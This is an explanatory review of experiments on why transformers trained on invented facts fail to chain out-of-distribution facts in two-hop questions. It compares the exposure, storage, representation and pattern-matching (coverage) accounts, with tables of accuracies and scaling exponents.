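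They divided the people into two groups of 50,000, keeping each person in the same group as their friends and enemies. The training text contained five differently worded biographies of every person, but its two-hop statements used only people from the first group, whether as the starting person, the bridge or the answer.

The network was a GPT-2 model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Karmim and colleagues trained it from scratch on 39.3 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on one-hop and two-hop questions about three quarters of the exposed group. They tested it on the remaining quarter and on the whole unexposed group.

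After training only on biographies and fine-tuning only on one-hop questions, the network correctly answered 97% of one-hop questions about the second group but only 1% of two-hop questions. Larger models, with 354 and 774 million parameters, also scored 1% on these two-hop questions, even after fine-tuning on two-hop questions about the first group.

Karmim and colleagues then tried nine ways of adding material about the exposed group to the training text. Some additions were English sentences, and others were structured triples, which list a person, a relation and a value with marker tokens between them. The additions also differed in whether they named the bridge, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford". The table gives accuracy as a proportion of questions.

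| Added material about the exposed group | Two-hop, exposed group | One-hop, unexposed group | Two-hop, unexposed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| English, bridge unnamed | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| English, bridge named | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Triples, bridge unnamed | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Triples, bridge named | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Triples, both versions | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
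| English, both versions | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| English and triples, both versions | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| All of the above | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

In the exposed group, an answer counts as correct if its first token is right. Two-hop accuracy in the unexposed group stays at chance whether the first token or the whole answer must match.

In three conditions the network also lost many single facts about the unexposed group, probably because the additions took up 70% of each training batch and left less room for the biographies. But these losses don't explain the two-hop failure. When Karmim and colleagues counted only questions for which the network could recall both single facts, its success rate for the unexposed group was still zero in all nine conditions.

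#### Why naming the bridge doesn't help on its own

On their own, sentences that name the bridge brought no improvement over plain biographies, even though they spell out the intermediate step. The network can predict "Delia Crane" after "Marcus Halloway's friend" from a single fact about Marcus, and "Ashford" after "Delia Crane was born in" from a single fact about Delia. No prediction in the sentence requires both facts, so training never rewards the network for finding the birth city of someone the text hasn't named, which is what it must do to answer the test question.

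Without the friend's name, the sentence reads "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", and the network has to predict "Ashford" from Marcus and the relation alone. It can either combine two facts or memorize the statement.

The logit lens again separates finding the bridge from using it. Karmim and colleagues applied it at the word "friend" in the examples where the bridge's name is a single token, about two thirds of them. After training on English sentences that named the bridge, the network gave the bridge's name a high probability but answered only 8% of two-hop questions correctly. After training on triples that omitted the bridge, the network gave its name a probability near a random baseline but answered 79% correctly. The probability curves were almost the same for exposed and unexposed people, so the difference between the groups must arise when the network uses the bridge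 to find the answer.

#### What the exposed group's scores mean

Karmim and colleagues interpret the exposed group's scores as transfer to unseen questions. The questions did not appear in fine-tuning, but the training text may already have stated that Marcus's friend was born in Ashford. The paper doesn't report that the researchers withheld such statements for the people in the test.

Judging by their other measurements, the network probably recalled some two-hop statements whole. In the best condition, it named a person's friend or enemy correctly only 60% of the time, although every two-hop question starts with one of these relations. It also answered only 60% of the two-hop questions for which it could recall both single facts, compared with 83% of all two-hop questions. If it always combined facts, it should do better when it can recall both. The comparison is rough, because the 83%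 counts only first tokens and the other figures may follow a stricter rule.

Three-hop accuracy also stayed low, never exceeding 0.15 in the exposed group even when two-hop accuracy was around 0.8. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the additions create associations tied to particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

The result for the unexposed group is more secure, but it supports a less specific claim than the one Ye and colleagues make. Unexposed people appear in no two-hop statement in any role, so all questions about them correspond to OO questions. Failure on these questions shows that some kind of exposure is still needed even with English wording and varied biographies. Only the experiments that separate the two steps show that a fact must have appeared as the second step.

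### Does the view explain the failure?

Ye and colleagues removed one use of a fact and the matching questions failed, so the requirement is more than a correlation. But this result doesn't explain why the network needs the exposure. By the end of the second phase, the network can use nearly all of the 38,000 ID facts as second steps, and it can state Michelle's birth year when asked directly. A general procedure for chaining facts would also cover her birth year. Saying that the network can't use her birth year as a second step because no training question did so comes close to restating the experiment's result.

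Ye and colleagues reply that the success on OI questions is the exception, and that the failure on the second step is to be expected. The bare statement (Barack, wife) and the question (Barack, wife, birth year) share the same hidden state at "wife". As training repeats the OOD marriages, their states move into the clusters that ID facts have already formed, and the later layers can then use them without further practice. Ye and colleagues even call this success "illusory", since the network hasn't learned to apply a bare fact as a first step in general.

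Unlike the first step, the second step uses a fact in a different context from its bare statement. In the statement, "birth year" follows "Michelle", while in the question it follows "Barack" and "wife". The network's states at "birth year" therefore differ, and training on one doesn't directly shape the other. Only questions that use the fact as a second step train the network to retrieve it in that context.

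The exposure view accounts well for the difference between OI and IO questions, and for the collapse of OI accuracy when training leaves out the ID atomic facts. But it assumes that the network must practise the second step separately for every fact. The effect of frequency supports that assumption but doesn't explain it. In the storage view, the network needs this practice because its upper layers need their own copy of each fact. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that training on bare statements teaches the upper layers only to pass on a finished answer, not to start from a bridge. Either mechanism would produce the requirement that Ye and colleagues found, so their ablation can't distinguish between them.

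Taken literally, the requirement is also too strict. Three methods raised accuracy on questions whose second fact had never served as the second step in a two-hop training question: Venuto and Venuto's placeholder format, the extra training that Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers, and the shared weights that Wang and colleagues tested. The placeholder format failed, however, when only the OOD facts appeared in it. Whether a fact needs this exposure therefore depends on the architecture and the format of single facts in training, as well as on the two-hop questions.

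## The representation view: the bridge is found in an unusable form

In the representation view, the network finds the bridge, Michelle, but can't look up her birth year, because the hidden state that represents her inside a two-hop question differs from the input token "Michelle". The network has learned to look up the year from the token but not from the hidden state, because only training questions that use this fact as the second step require a lookup from the hidden state.

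Zhang and colleagues developed this explanation for a standard transformer, and Fu and colleagues developed it for a looped transformer, in which both steps can use all the stored facts.

### Exchanging one Michelle for another

Zhang and colleagues began by testing whether the first step produces a usable bridge. In training questions such as (Barack, wife, birth year), they replaced the layer 5 state at "wife" with the layer 5 state at "mother" from the single fact (Malia, mother) and checked whether the answer was still 1964.

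Early in training, the state at "birth year" might already contain the memorized answer, so they also replaced it with the state from another question that had the same second relation but a different answer. If the network still produced 1964, it must have used the inserted Michelle. Inserting random noise instead lowered accuracy, which confirms that the answer depends on this position.

At first the exchange rarely worked. Its success rate then rose for states from ID facts, together with accuracy on II questions, and later for states from OOD facts, together with accuracy on OI questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network generalizes once its later layers process all versions of an entity in the same way, which agrees with the clustering that Ye and colleagues measured.

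The match between these curves is weaker evidence than it seems. Because the state at "mother" doesn't depend on what follows it, combining it with a "birth year" state from elsewhere nearly recreates the question (Malia, mother, birth year). If Malia's mother is an OOD fact, the recreated question is an OI question, so the two curves should rise together almost by construction. The test does show that the layer 5 state can carry the result of the first step, so the failure on IO questions must come from the second step.

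### What single facts teach the upper layers

Zhang and colleagues explain that failure by comparing what the upper layers have to do in each case:

| Input | Result after layer 5 | Work left for layers 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| (Michelle, birth year) | 1964, at "birth year" | pass 1964 on to the output |
| (Barack, wife, birth year) | Michelle at "wife", the relation at "birth year" | combine the two to get 1964 |

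They call the first task mapping and the second reasoning. A single fact trains the upper layers only in mapping, no matter how often it is repeated.

To test this, they tried to predict the final hidden state at the relation from an earlier state at the same position, using one matrix *W* for all facts:

*h*(final layer) ≈ *W* · *h*(layer ℓ)

They fitted *W* on some examples and tested it on others. For single facts, the prediction from layer 5 was almost perfect. For two-hop questions, the same prediction at the second relation was clearly worse from layer 5 and improved gradually when they started from later layers.

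If one matrix can replace layers 6 to 8 even for single facts it was not fitted on, those layers aren't looking up each answer separately. The result for two-hop questions is harder to interpret because, after layer 5, the state at "birth year" still represents only the relation. No function of that state alone, linear or not, could produce 1964. The poor fit shows that the bridge hasn't reached that position yet, but not what kind of computation follows when it does.

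In a second, more direct experiment, Zhang and colleagues blocked attention between two positions in three consecutive layers at a time. For single facts, they stopped the relation from attending to the subject, which reduced accuracy sharply in the lower layers but only slightly in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, they stopped the second relation from attending to the first, which had almost no effect in the lower layers but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8. The upper layers thus have to fetch an entity from another position in two-hop questions but hardly ever in single facts.

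These findings fit the storage view equally well, because under that view too, the lower layers look up single facts. An experiment that changes the upper layers is more likely to distinguish the two views.

### Training the upper layers on their own

Zhang and colleagues started from a network with 3.5 million steps of standard training. By then it did well on II and OI questions, and its states for each entity had become consistent. They then repeated the following round many times:

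1. Continue standard training for a while, so that the network keeps its existing abilities.
2. From the two-hop training questions, collect the layer 5 states that represent each entity as a bridge and each relation as a second relation.
3. For every OOD fact, feed the matching pair of states into layer 6, for example those for Michelle and "birth year", and train layers 6 to 8 to output 1964.

This training raised accuracy on IO and OO questions from near zero, though the paper plots the improvement without stating final accuracies. Going from the states for Michelle and "birth year" to 1964 is the second half of an IO question, so the upper layers may have learned to read a new kind of input, or they may have learned only the facts.

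Zhang and colleagues reported numerical results for two related experiments. In the first, they added an extra step after each pass through the training data. They fed all atomic facts directly into layer 5 as *embeddings*, the vectors that normally enter the network at the bottom, and trained only the upper four layers on them. In the second, they removed the atomic facts from ordinary training and used embeddings to teach them to the lower four and upper four layers separately.

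| Training | IO | OI | OO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | almost 0% | over 80% | almost 0% |
| Standard, plus all facts to the upper half | nearly 100% | about 6% | about 4% |
| All facts to each half separately | high | 25% | 15% |

The second row of the table is hard to explain by missing second facts alone. The near-perfect IO score shows that the upper half can now supply the OOD facts, yet the network still fails almost all OO questions. The collapse on OI questions suggests that the failure now occurs at the first step.

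Zhang and colleagues suspect that learning the same facts in two forms disturbs the states that represent the bridge. Another possible explanation is that the upper half, which can now look up single facts by itself, takes over this work from the lower half. The network would then still state OOD facts correctly but find the bridge too late. Training the halves separately forces the lower half to learn the facts, so the partial recovery in the third row fits both explanations.

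### How different the two forms are

In the standard network, the bridge state has little in common with the bridge entity's representation as an input. Zhang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.35 between the state at the first relation after layer 4 and the bridge entity's embedding. The similarity was −0.003 between the layer 5 state at the first relation and the layer 1 state that the entity produces when it is the input.

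*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) tested whether a GPT-2 network treats the two forms as equivalent. In the running example, this means taking the state at "wife" from (Barack, wife) and inserting it at the position of "Michelle" in (Michelle, birth year). If the network recognized the inserted state as Michelle, it should have produced 1964. The network failed this test completely for OOD questions.

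They attribute this to a gap between how the network represents Michelle as an output and how it represents her as an input. Ordinary training doesn't require the two to match, and one of their remedies is to add examples in which the network repeats an entity. They also found that stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights brought the two forms closer. As the forms converged during training, accuracy on new two-hop questions rose.

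This supports a mismatch in form but doesn't rule out missing storage. In a standard network, a state inserted above the layers that store a fact would not retrieve that fact even if the state had the right form.

### A looped network that finds the bridge but can't use it

Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by studying a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers twice. They trained it for 3,000 epochs on their two-graph dataset, in which all two-hop training questions come from the first graph. They also applied the output layer after the first run of the block to see what each run contributes.

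| Examples | Correct after first pass | Correct after second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts, both graphs | 100% | 100% |
| Two-hop training questions | 8.8% | 100% |
| New questions, first graph (ID) | 0.9% | 71.1% |
| New questions, second graph (OOD) | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The block can recall every fact in one pass. Only 8.8% of two-hop training answers are available in the first pass, so the block doesn't memorize most of them there. The second pass does most of the combining, as intended, using the same weights that hold all the facts. The network still fails on most OOD questions.

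After the first pass, the logit lens gave the correct bridge a probability of 1.000 on both test sets, so the first step, finding the bridge, isn't the cause of the failure. But the cosine similarity between the bridge state and the bridge's embedding was only 0.327 for ID questions and 0.266 for OOD questions.

These two measurements are compatible because the output layer only compares scores. Each token's score is the dot product of the state with that token's embedding. Suppose every embedding has length 1, the state has length 50, and its cosine similarity is 0.3 with Michelle's embedding and zero with all others. Michelle's token then scores 15 and every other token scores 0. Since *e*¹⁵ is about 3.3 million, Michelle's token gets a probability above 0.999 even with a thousand other tokens.

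The second pass, however, receives the whole vector. A cosine of 0.327 means only 0.327² ≈ 11% of the state's squared length lies in the direction of the embedding. For OOD questions the share is about 7%. The block learned single facts from clean embeddings, but its input is now a vector that mostly points in other directions.

Fu and colleagues tested whether this was the obstacle by correcting the state between the two passes. At the position of the first relation, they mixed the state *H* with the embedding of the token *b* that the logit lens ranked highest:

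*H*new = (1 − α) *H* + α Norm(*W*[*b*])

Here *W*[*b*] is the embedding of *b*, Norm rescales it, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the state is unchanged, and at α = 1 the embedding replaces it entirely. The correction uses the network's own top prediction, so it adds no outside information about the right answer.

With α = 0.1, OOD accuracy rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At α ≈ 0.5, accuracy on both test sets was close to 100%.

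The cosine alone can't explain why the uncorrected network did so much better on ID questions, because 0.327 and 0.266 are not far apart. Another reason is probably that entities from the first graph served as bridges in training, so the block could learn to use their states despite the poor match. Entities from the second graph never served as bridges in training, so, as Fu and colleagues point out, the network was under no direct pressure to align their bridge states with their embeddings.

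### Missing storage or unreadable input?

For a standard network, the storage view and the representation view can be the same claim. Layers 6 to 8 store Michelle's birth year, as the term is used here, if they produce 1964 from her state and the state for "birth year". If they don't, the fact may be missing from those layers (the storage view), or her state may be in a form they can't use (the representation view). These explanations differ only if the layers could produce 1964 from a different representation of Michelle.

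Zhang and colleagues write that the failure does not stem from missing knowledge. This is true of the network as a whole, which can output the fact. But by their account, training on single facts teaches the upper layers only to pass on a finished answer, so these layers never learn when Michelle was born. Wang and colleagues mean much the same when they say that the fact is not stored in the upper layers.

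The standard dataset also makes an unreadable input less plausible. Many training questions use Michelle as a bridge to her ID facts, and many others end in "birth year", so the upper layers have been trained on both states and only the combination is new. Because the facts are random, the model cannot infer from other combinations that this one leads to 1964. The second step has to retrieve the answer from weights it can access.

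The extra training of layers 6 to 8 included these combinations for all OOD facts. A more informative experiment would train the layers on half of the OOD facts and test the model on IO questions whose second fact is in the other half. Accuracy should improve for both halves if the layers had lacked only the ability to read the bridge, but only for the trained half if they had lacked the facts.

The correction experiment by Fu and colleagues does separate the two explanations, because the correction changes no weights and so can't add facts. Nearly all the facts needed for the OOD questions must already have been available to the second pass, but the form of the bridge kept the network from using them. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found a related effect in the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing only the bridge state with the model's own representation of the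 correct entity raised two-hop accuracy on newly taught facts from 21–28% to 54–55%.

The correction doesn't show that form is the main obstacle in a standard network. Giving layer 6 a clean embedding of Michelle would help only if the layers from 6 onward could supply her birth year.

The looped network that Kohli and colleagues trained on the single-graph dataset learned to answer OO questions without the correction. Under the representation view, this could be because questions about Michelle's ID facts train the network to read her state in the single-graph design, whereas the two-graph design gives it no such training on the OOD entities. But the two datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't establish that this is why one network succeeded and the other failed.

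## The pattern-matching view: generalization without a reusable rule

In the pattern-matching view, a network learns which beginnings of questions are interchangeable, rather than a general procedure for combining facts. For example, (Barack, wife) and (Malia, mother) are interchangeable because both lead to Michelle. If the network has learned an answer about Malia's mother, it can give the same answer about Barack's wife. This takes more than guessing from the subject alone, but it works only if training included a question whose beginning is interchangeable with the new one's.

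Chang and colleagues made this idea precise enough that a program can check which questions fall under it before anyone trains a network. Their definitions refer only to the training data, so the prediction is the same for every architecture.

### When two beginnings are interchangeable

Take two beginnings and look for *shared contexts*, meaning second relations that follow both of them in training questions. The two beginnings are *functionally k-equivalent* if they meet two conditions:

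1. They have at least *k* shared contexts in the training set.
2. In every shared context, both questions have the same answer.

In the full definition, any part of a question can play the role of the beginning, with the remaining tokens as its context. The threshold *k* is the amount of evidence needed before the learner exchanges one part for another.

Suppose the training set contains these answers about Michelle:

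| Second relation | (Barack, wife, ...) | (Malia, mother, ...) |
|---|---|---|
| university | Princeton | Princeton |
| birthplace | Chicago | Chicago |
| birth year | held out | 1964 |
| profession | not in training | not in training |

The beginnings (Barack, wife) and (Malia, mother) share two contexts, "university" and "birthplace", and their answers agree in both, so they are functionally 2-equivalent. To answer (Barack, wife, birth year), the learner replaces (Barack, wife) with (Malia, mother), which gives a training question whose answer is 1964. A learner that required three shared contexts would not make this swap.

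Michelle's profession is an OOD fact in this example. Training includes the fact on its own, but no two-hop training question ends with it. Swapping the beginning of (Barack, wife, profession) produces (Malia, mother, profession), which isn't in the training set either, and the same is true for every other route to Michelle. Swapping "profession" would only work with another relation that gives the same answers, and such a relation almost never exists when the facts are random.

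Swaps can also form chains. (Barack, wife) and (Sasha, mother) may share no context, but the learner can still exchange them if each is equivalent to (Malia, mother). The *k-coverage* of a training set is the set of all questions that such chains connect to a training question.

A cautious learner has good reason to require more than one shared context. If there are 50 equally likely answers, two beginnings with different bridges have a 2% chance of agreeing in a given context, but only a 0.04% chance of agreeing in two.

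### Accuracy rises with the evidence

Chang and colleagues designed their data so that pattern matching was the main way to generalize. They used two random tables, *f*₁ and *f*₂, and trained GPT-2 networks only on two-hop questions:

*b* = *f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *t* = *f*₂(*b*, *x*₃)

Here *b* is the bridge and *t* is the answer. The training set contains no bare facts, and the two steps use different tables, so a network can't reuse one lookup for both.

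The main experiment used 50 tokens, so each table had 2,500 entries. Chang and colleagues excluded 30% of each table from training. This left about 1,750 beginnings with 35 possible contexts each, or roughly 61,000 questions. They drew 10,000 of these for training.

One shared context was not enough in practice. Even 5,000 training questions would have put every held-out ID question inside coverage at *k* = 1, but the network trained on 10,000 did not answer them all correctly. Its accuracy depended on the highest *k* at which a question remained inside coverage. It learned questions with strong evidence much faster than those with weak evidence, which still lagged after long training. Accuracy on questions outside coverage stayed at the chance level of about 1/50 throughout 50,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

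The questions outside coverage are only a control, since no learner could know the answers. The evidence for pattern matching is the gradual improvement inside coverage. However, a beginning that occurs often in training tends to share more contexts, and the model also gets more practice with it. The experiment doesn't fully separate these two effects.

The network's hidden states were more similar when they shared a bridge than when they didn't, and this difference followed the same gradient, growing larger for questions with stronger evidence. Patching confirmed that the answers depended on these states. The clusters resemble those Ye and colleagues found, but here they formed without any bare facts identifying the bridge.

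The logit lens could not decode the bridge from these clusters, but it could from layer 3 onward when Chang and colleagues used the same table for both steps and added all 2,500 bare facts.

They also tested a task in which *x*₂ influences the second lookup directly, as well as through the bridge. Two beginnings with the same bridge are then interchangeable only if they also share *x*₂. As the view predicts, the network did much worse, failing to generalize fully in the usual training time even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible questions. After 36,000 epochs it reached 96%, but its states clustered by the combination of bridge and *x*₂ instead of by the bridge alone.

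A network that looked up each step separately would also have trouble with this task. Its second table would need an entry for every combination of bridge, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and each entry would be used in only about one question on average. With so little reuse, the poor result doesn't clearly favour pattern matching over separate lookups.

### How much data the network needs

The definition of coverage also predicts how the required number of training questions, *N*, grows with the number of tokens, *n*. The main steps can be sketched without the full proof:

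1. There are *n*³ possible questions, and training contains a fraction *q* = *N*/*n*³ of them.
2. Two beginnings with the same bridge have *n* possible contexts. On average, training combines both beginnings with about *nq*² of these.
3. If *nq*² is small, the probability that the two beginnings share at least *k* contexts is roughly (*nq*²)ᵏ, apart from a constant factor.
4. Each beginning has about *n* possible partners with the same bridge. For it to have at least one equivalent partner, *n*(*nq*²)ᵏ must be about 1.
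5. Solving for *q* and multiplying by *n*³ gives *N* ≈ *n*^*c*, where *c* = 2.5 − 0.5/*k*.

The exponent is 2 for *k* = 1 and 2.25 for *k* = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as *k* grows. Chang and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, this much data is enough to connect all beginnings with the same bridge when *n* is large. They also proved that, for *k* of at least 2, somewhat less data leaves gaps for some two-hop tasks. An earlier version of the paper, *The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025), derived only that the requirement grows at least quadratically.

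The theorem describes an ideal learner that answers every question inside *k*-coverage. To see whether real networks need similar amounts of data, Chang and colleagues looked for the smallest training set that let a network reach 99% accuracy on held-out ID questions within 100 epochs of reaching 99% on the training set. They repeated this for 50 to 200 tokens and fitted a power law to the results.

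They also measured two tasks that the theorem doesn't cover. In the parallel two-hop task, two separate lookups each produce an intermediate result, and a third lookup combines them. The three-hop task chains three lookups. The table gives the exponents from their main comparison and from networks of three sizes.

| Task | Main comparison | 68 million parameters | 96 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
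| Two-hop | 2.26 | 2.13 | 2.26 | 2.28 |
| Parallel two-hop | 2.43 | 2.47 | 2.35 | 2.17 |
| Three-hop | 2.58 | 2.61 | 2.50 | 2.60 |

Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the required data by about 4.8 at an exponent of 2.26 and by about 6 at an exponent of 2.58. Writing out the intermediate results before the answer lowered the three-hop exponent from 2.58 to 1.76.

The two-hop measurements agree with the theorem, but they can't establish which *k* a network uses. Chang and colleagues located each data threshold only to within 25%, which could shift an exponent by up to about 0.2 over this range of *n*, a large part of the predicted range from 2 to 2.5. They conclude that the exponents stay the same as networks grow. This holds reasonably well for the two-hop and three-hop tasks, but the parallel task's exponent falls from 2.47 to 2.17. Mamba, which doesn't rely on attention, also gave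 a two-hop exponent within the predicted range, though they tested it only up to 100 tokens.

### Sequences of functions that do the same thing

A similar pattern appears when networks learn to apply functions instead of recalling facts. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on inputs that list several functions followed by a string of letters. Their "direct models" had to output the final string without writing out any intermediate ones. The tests used new sequences of familiar functions.

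Two sequences of operations are *composition equivalent* if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs. For many strings, sorting the letters and then removing the consonants gives the same result as doing it in the opposite order. A test sequence can therefore look new even though the network already learned the sequence's effect during training.

Pruthi and colleagues controlled this overlap with two sets of six functions. One set consists of random ciphers, each of which replaces every letter according to a fixed table. Different sequences of these ciphers almost never have the same effect. The other set consists of string operations such as sorting, extracting vowels and finding the most frequent letter, and different sequences of these often do have the same effect. In some experiments they also added an identity function, which leaves the string unchanged, so moving it within a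 sequence creates a new sequence with the same effect.

| Functions | Identity function | Direct models' accuracy on new sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | no | 0% for every length from two to six |
| Ciphers | yes | near-perfect |
| String operations | no | substantial, especially for four to six functions |
| String operations | yes | near-perfect |

Missing information alone doesn't explain the score of zero in the cipher experiment. Suppose the training set lacks "A then C" but includes "A then D", "B then D" and "B then C". Applying "A then D", undoing "B then D" and then applying "B then C" has the same effect as "A then C". The training examples can therefore determine the answer, but the direct models didn't produce it. Models that learned to write out every intermediate string were nearly perfect on the same split.

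Pruthi and colleagues varied the share of test sequences, each made of six string operations, that had an equivalent in training. Accuracy was 0.4% when none did, 10.0% when half did and 78.2% when all did. They counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of random inputs. When they raised this threshold to 95%, accuracy was 84% even when no test sequence counted as having an equivalent, because weaker matches remained.

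When sequences are grouped this loosely, holding out a whole class can also hold out certain endings, which may cause some of the drop in accuracy. In the examples that Pruthi and colleagues show, sequences in the same class often end with the same functions.

They studied this second influence separately, under the name *module coverage*. It concerns where each function appears in training and is unrelated to *k*-coverage. For sequences of *k* functions, they measured the mismatch between training and test as

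*D*pos = (1/*k*) Σⱼ KL(*P*test(*T*ⱼ) ‖ *P*train(*T*ⱼ))

*T*ⱼ is the function in position *j*. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. Accuracy fell steadily as *D*pos increased, even for models that wrote out the intermediate strings. This finding resembles the exposure view's requirement that a fact has served as a second step, but it concerns the positions of functions.

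When Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs, equivalent sequences also mattered. Accuracy rose substantially if the fine-tuning data contained other implementations of the tested functions, and only slightly if it didn't.

These experiments support the view by analogy. Their direct models trained for only 100 to 200 epochs, whereas the networks that Wang and colleagues trained on facts needed more than 1,000 epochs to generalize. The cipher networks might have improved with more training, although a larger 12-layer version failed in the same way.

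### Applying the view to invented facts

The pattern-matching view easily explains success on held-out II questions in the standard dataset. At φ = 7.2, training combines the average ID fact with 7.2 of the 19 ID facts that could follow it. Two ID facts that lead to the same bridge therefore share about 19 × (7.2/19)² ≈ 2.7 contexts, and many other facts lead to that bridge too. The model should be able to answer nearly every held-out II question by swapping the first fact for another that leads to the same bridge.

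OO and IO questions have no such connection because no two-hop training question ends with the required second fact. The view also predicts what Ye and colleagues found when they removed the training questions that used a fact as the second step, since no questions then remain to swap into.

OI questions are harder to explain. The OOD fact that Barack's wife is Michelle appears in no two-hop training question, so (Barack, wife) shares no context with any other beginning. Taken literally, the definition implies that networks should fail on these questions, yet they can learn them.

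The definition compares only inputs of the same length, which leaves out bare statements. One could extend it by treating the end of a bare statement as another context. (Barack, wife) and (Malia, mother) would then share a context in which both give Michelle, and OI questions would fall inside coverage at *k* = 1. This extension would also explain why OI accuracy collapsed when Ye and colleagues removed the ID atomic facts. It doesn't explain why their networks with 50% and 30% ID facts failed on OI questions, since those training sets still contained the shared bare answers.

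The same extension explains Venuto and Venuto's results with the placeholder format. A statement such as (Michelle, placeholder, birth year) has the same form as a two-hop question, so (Michelle, placeholder) can become interchangeable with (Malia, mother). Replacing (Malia, mother) with (Michelle, placeholder) then leads to Michelle's OOD birth year. It also explains why the format failed when only OOD facts appeared in it, since the two pairs then share no contexts and can't become interchangeable.

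Kohli and colleagues trained a looped transformer that learned to answer OO questions from data on which a standard transformer failed. Coverage depends only on the data, so it can't explain why only the looped one succeeded.

Chang and colleagues reply that coverage limits pattern matching, but that other architectures may add a second mechanism, *shared-operator generalization*, in which a network reuses one computation at several steps. Their task gives a network little opportunity to do this because the two steps use different tables. In the standard dataset, both steps draw on the same facts, so a looped transformer can apply the same lookup twice.

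The reply is reasonable, but the view becomes hard to refute if every success outside coverage counts as evidence of another mechanism. Testing the view requires specifying in advance which networks will have that mechanism. Shared layers alone do not reliably predict it, since the looped transformer of Zhang and colleagues fell short of perfect OO accuracy and the plain one of Fu and colleagues failed on most OOD questions.

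## Why comparing facts generalizes when chaining them does not

A standard transformer can combine OOD facts when the task is to compare them. Wang and colleagues trained a network with the same eight-layer design on questions such as whether Barack is younger than Michelle. It eventually answered correctly even for facts that training had never used in a comparison. Two-hop questions also combine two stored facts, so an explanation of the two-hop failure has to account for this success too.

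### The comparison task

The dataset has 1,000 entities and 20 attributes. Each entity has a random value for each attribute, drawn from 20 ordered values. This gives 20,000 atomic facts, such as (Michelle, birth year, 1964), which Wang and colleagues divide into 18,000 ID and 2,000 OOD facts. Training includes all 20,000 facts as bare statements but uses only the ID facts in comparisons.

A comparison question names an attribute and two entities, and the network answers with one of three labels that belong to the attribute. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the ages of the first and second person, the rules for the attribute "age" are:

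- If *v*₁ < *v*₂, the answer is "younger".
- If *v*₁ = *v*₂, the answer is "same age".
- If *v*₁ > *v*₂, the answer is "older".

At φ = 7.2, training contains 7.2 × 18,000 = 129,600 comparisons, less than 1% of the 20 × 900 × 899 ≈ 16 million that the ID facts allow. The network again fitted the training set early and generalized much later, but this time it also learned to answer OOD questions.

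### Two lookups side by side

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit with patching and the logit lens, as they did for two-hop questions. Take the question (birth year, Barack, Michelle), with the possible labels "earlier", "same year" and "later". After long training, the computation runs as follows:

1. In layers 1 to 5, the network looks up both birth years at once. The state at "Barack" comes to represent 1961 and the state at "Michelle" 1964.
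2. Separately, the state at "birth year" comes to represent the three possible labels.
3. In layers 6 to 8, the network compares the two years and fetches the label "earlier".

Changing the first person did not affect the middle state at the second person, so the second lookup doesn't depend on the first. In a two-hop question it does, because the network has to find Barack's wife before it can look up her birth year. The table traces one OOD fact, Michelle's birth year, through both circuits.

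| | Two-hop question (Barack, wife, birth year) | Comparison (birth year, Barack, Michelle) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 to 5 | find Michelle | find 1961 and 1964 |
| Layers 6 to 8 | look up Michelle's birth year | compare 1961 with 1964 |
| Where the network needs the OOD fact | upper layers | lower layers |
| Does training on the bare fact put it there? | no | yes |

For comparisons, one copy of each fact in the lower layers is enough. The upper layers need only the order of the 20 values, or 20 × 20 = 400 pairs. Each pair comes up about 129,600 / 400 = 324 times in training, so an OOD comparison uses a pair the upper layers have already learned. But for two-hop questions, the upper layers need tens of thousands of unrelated facts, and learning one doesn't help with another.

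Wang and colleagues infer the single copy of each fact from the parallel lookups, without having located the stored facts directly. The word order also offers some support. A bare fact names the entity first, as in (Michelle, birth year), while a comparison names the attribute first. If the network had learned a separate lookup for each order, it would have failed to compare OOD facts, which appear in training only with the entity first. Its success suggests that both orders use the same stored fact.

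### Can the other views explain the exception?

The comparison result rules out the simplest version of the exposure view, that a network can't combine a fact until training has combined it with another. Ye and colleagues make a narrower claim, about facts that serve as a second step. The result doesn't contradict that claim, because a comparison question names both people and so has no second step in this sense. The claim still needs an explanation of why exposure matters only for the second step, which the storage view provides.

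Their explanation for the success on OI questions doesn't apply to comparisons either, because a comparison has a different word order and doesn't share a hidden state with the bare statement. The network must have learned to retrieve OOD facts in a context where training never used them. Ye and colleagues consider this kind of retrieval the main difficulty of the second step.

The representation view explains this more easily, because a comparison never uses the result of one lookup as the input to another. The upper layers receive two values in a form they processed throughout training. The comparison only requires the state for 1964 to be similar whether it comes from an ID or an OOD fact. The exchange test that Zhang and colleagues used for bridge entities could check this. If so, replacing Michelle's 1964 with another person's 1964 should leave the answer unchanged.

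Comparisons are the hardest case to explain as pattern matching. Michelle's birth year appears in no training comparison, so no shared context shows that she is interchangeable with anyone else born in 1964. By Chang and colleagues' definition, the question is outside coverage, and a pure pattern matcher should fail. Counting bare statements as shared contexts would put the question within coverage, as it did for OI questions, but the definition would also have to ignore the difference in word order.

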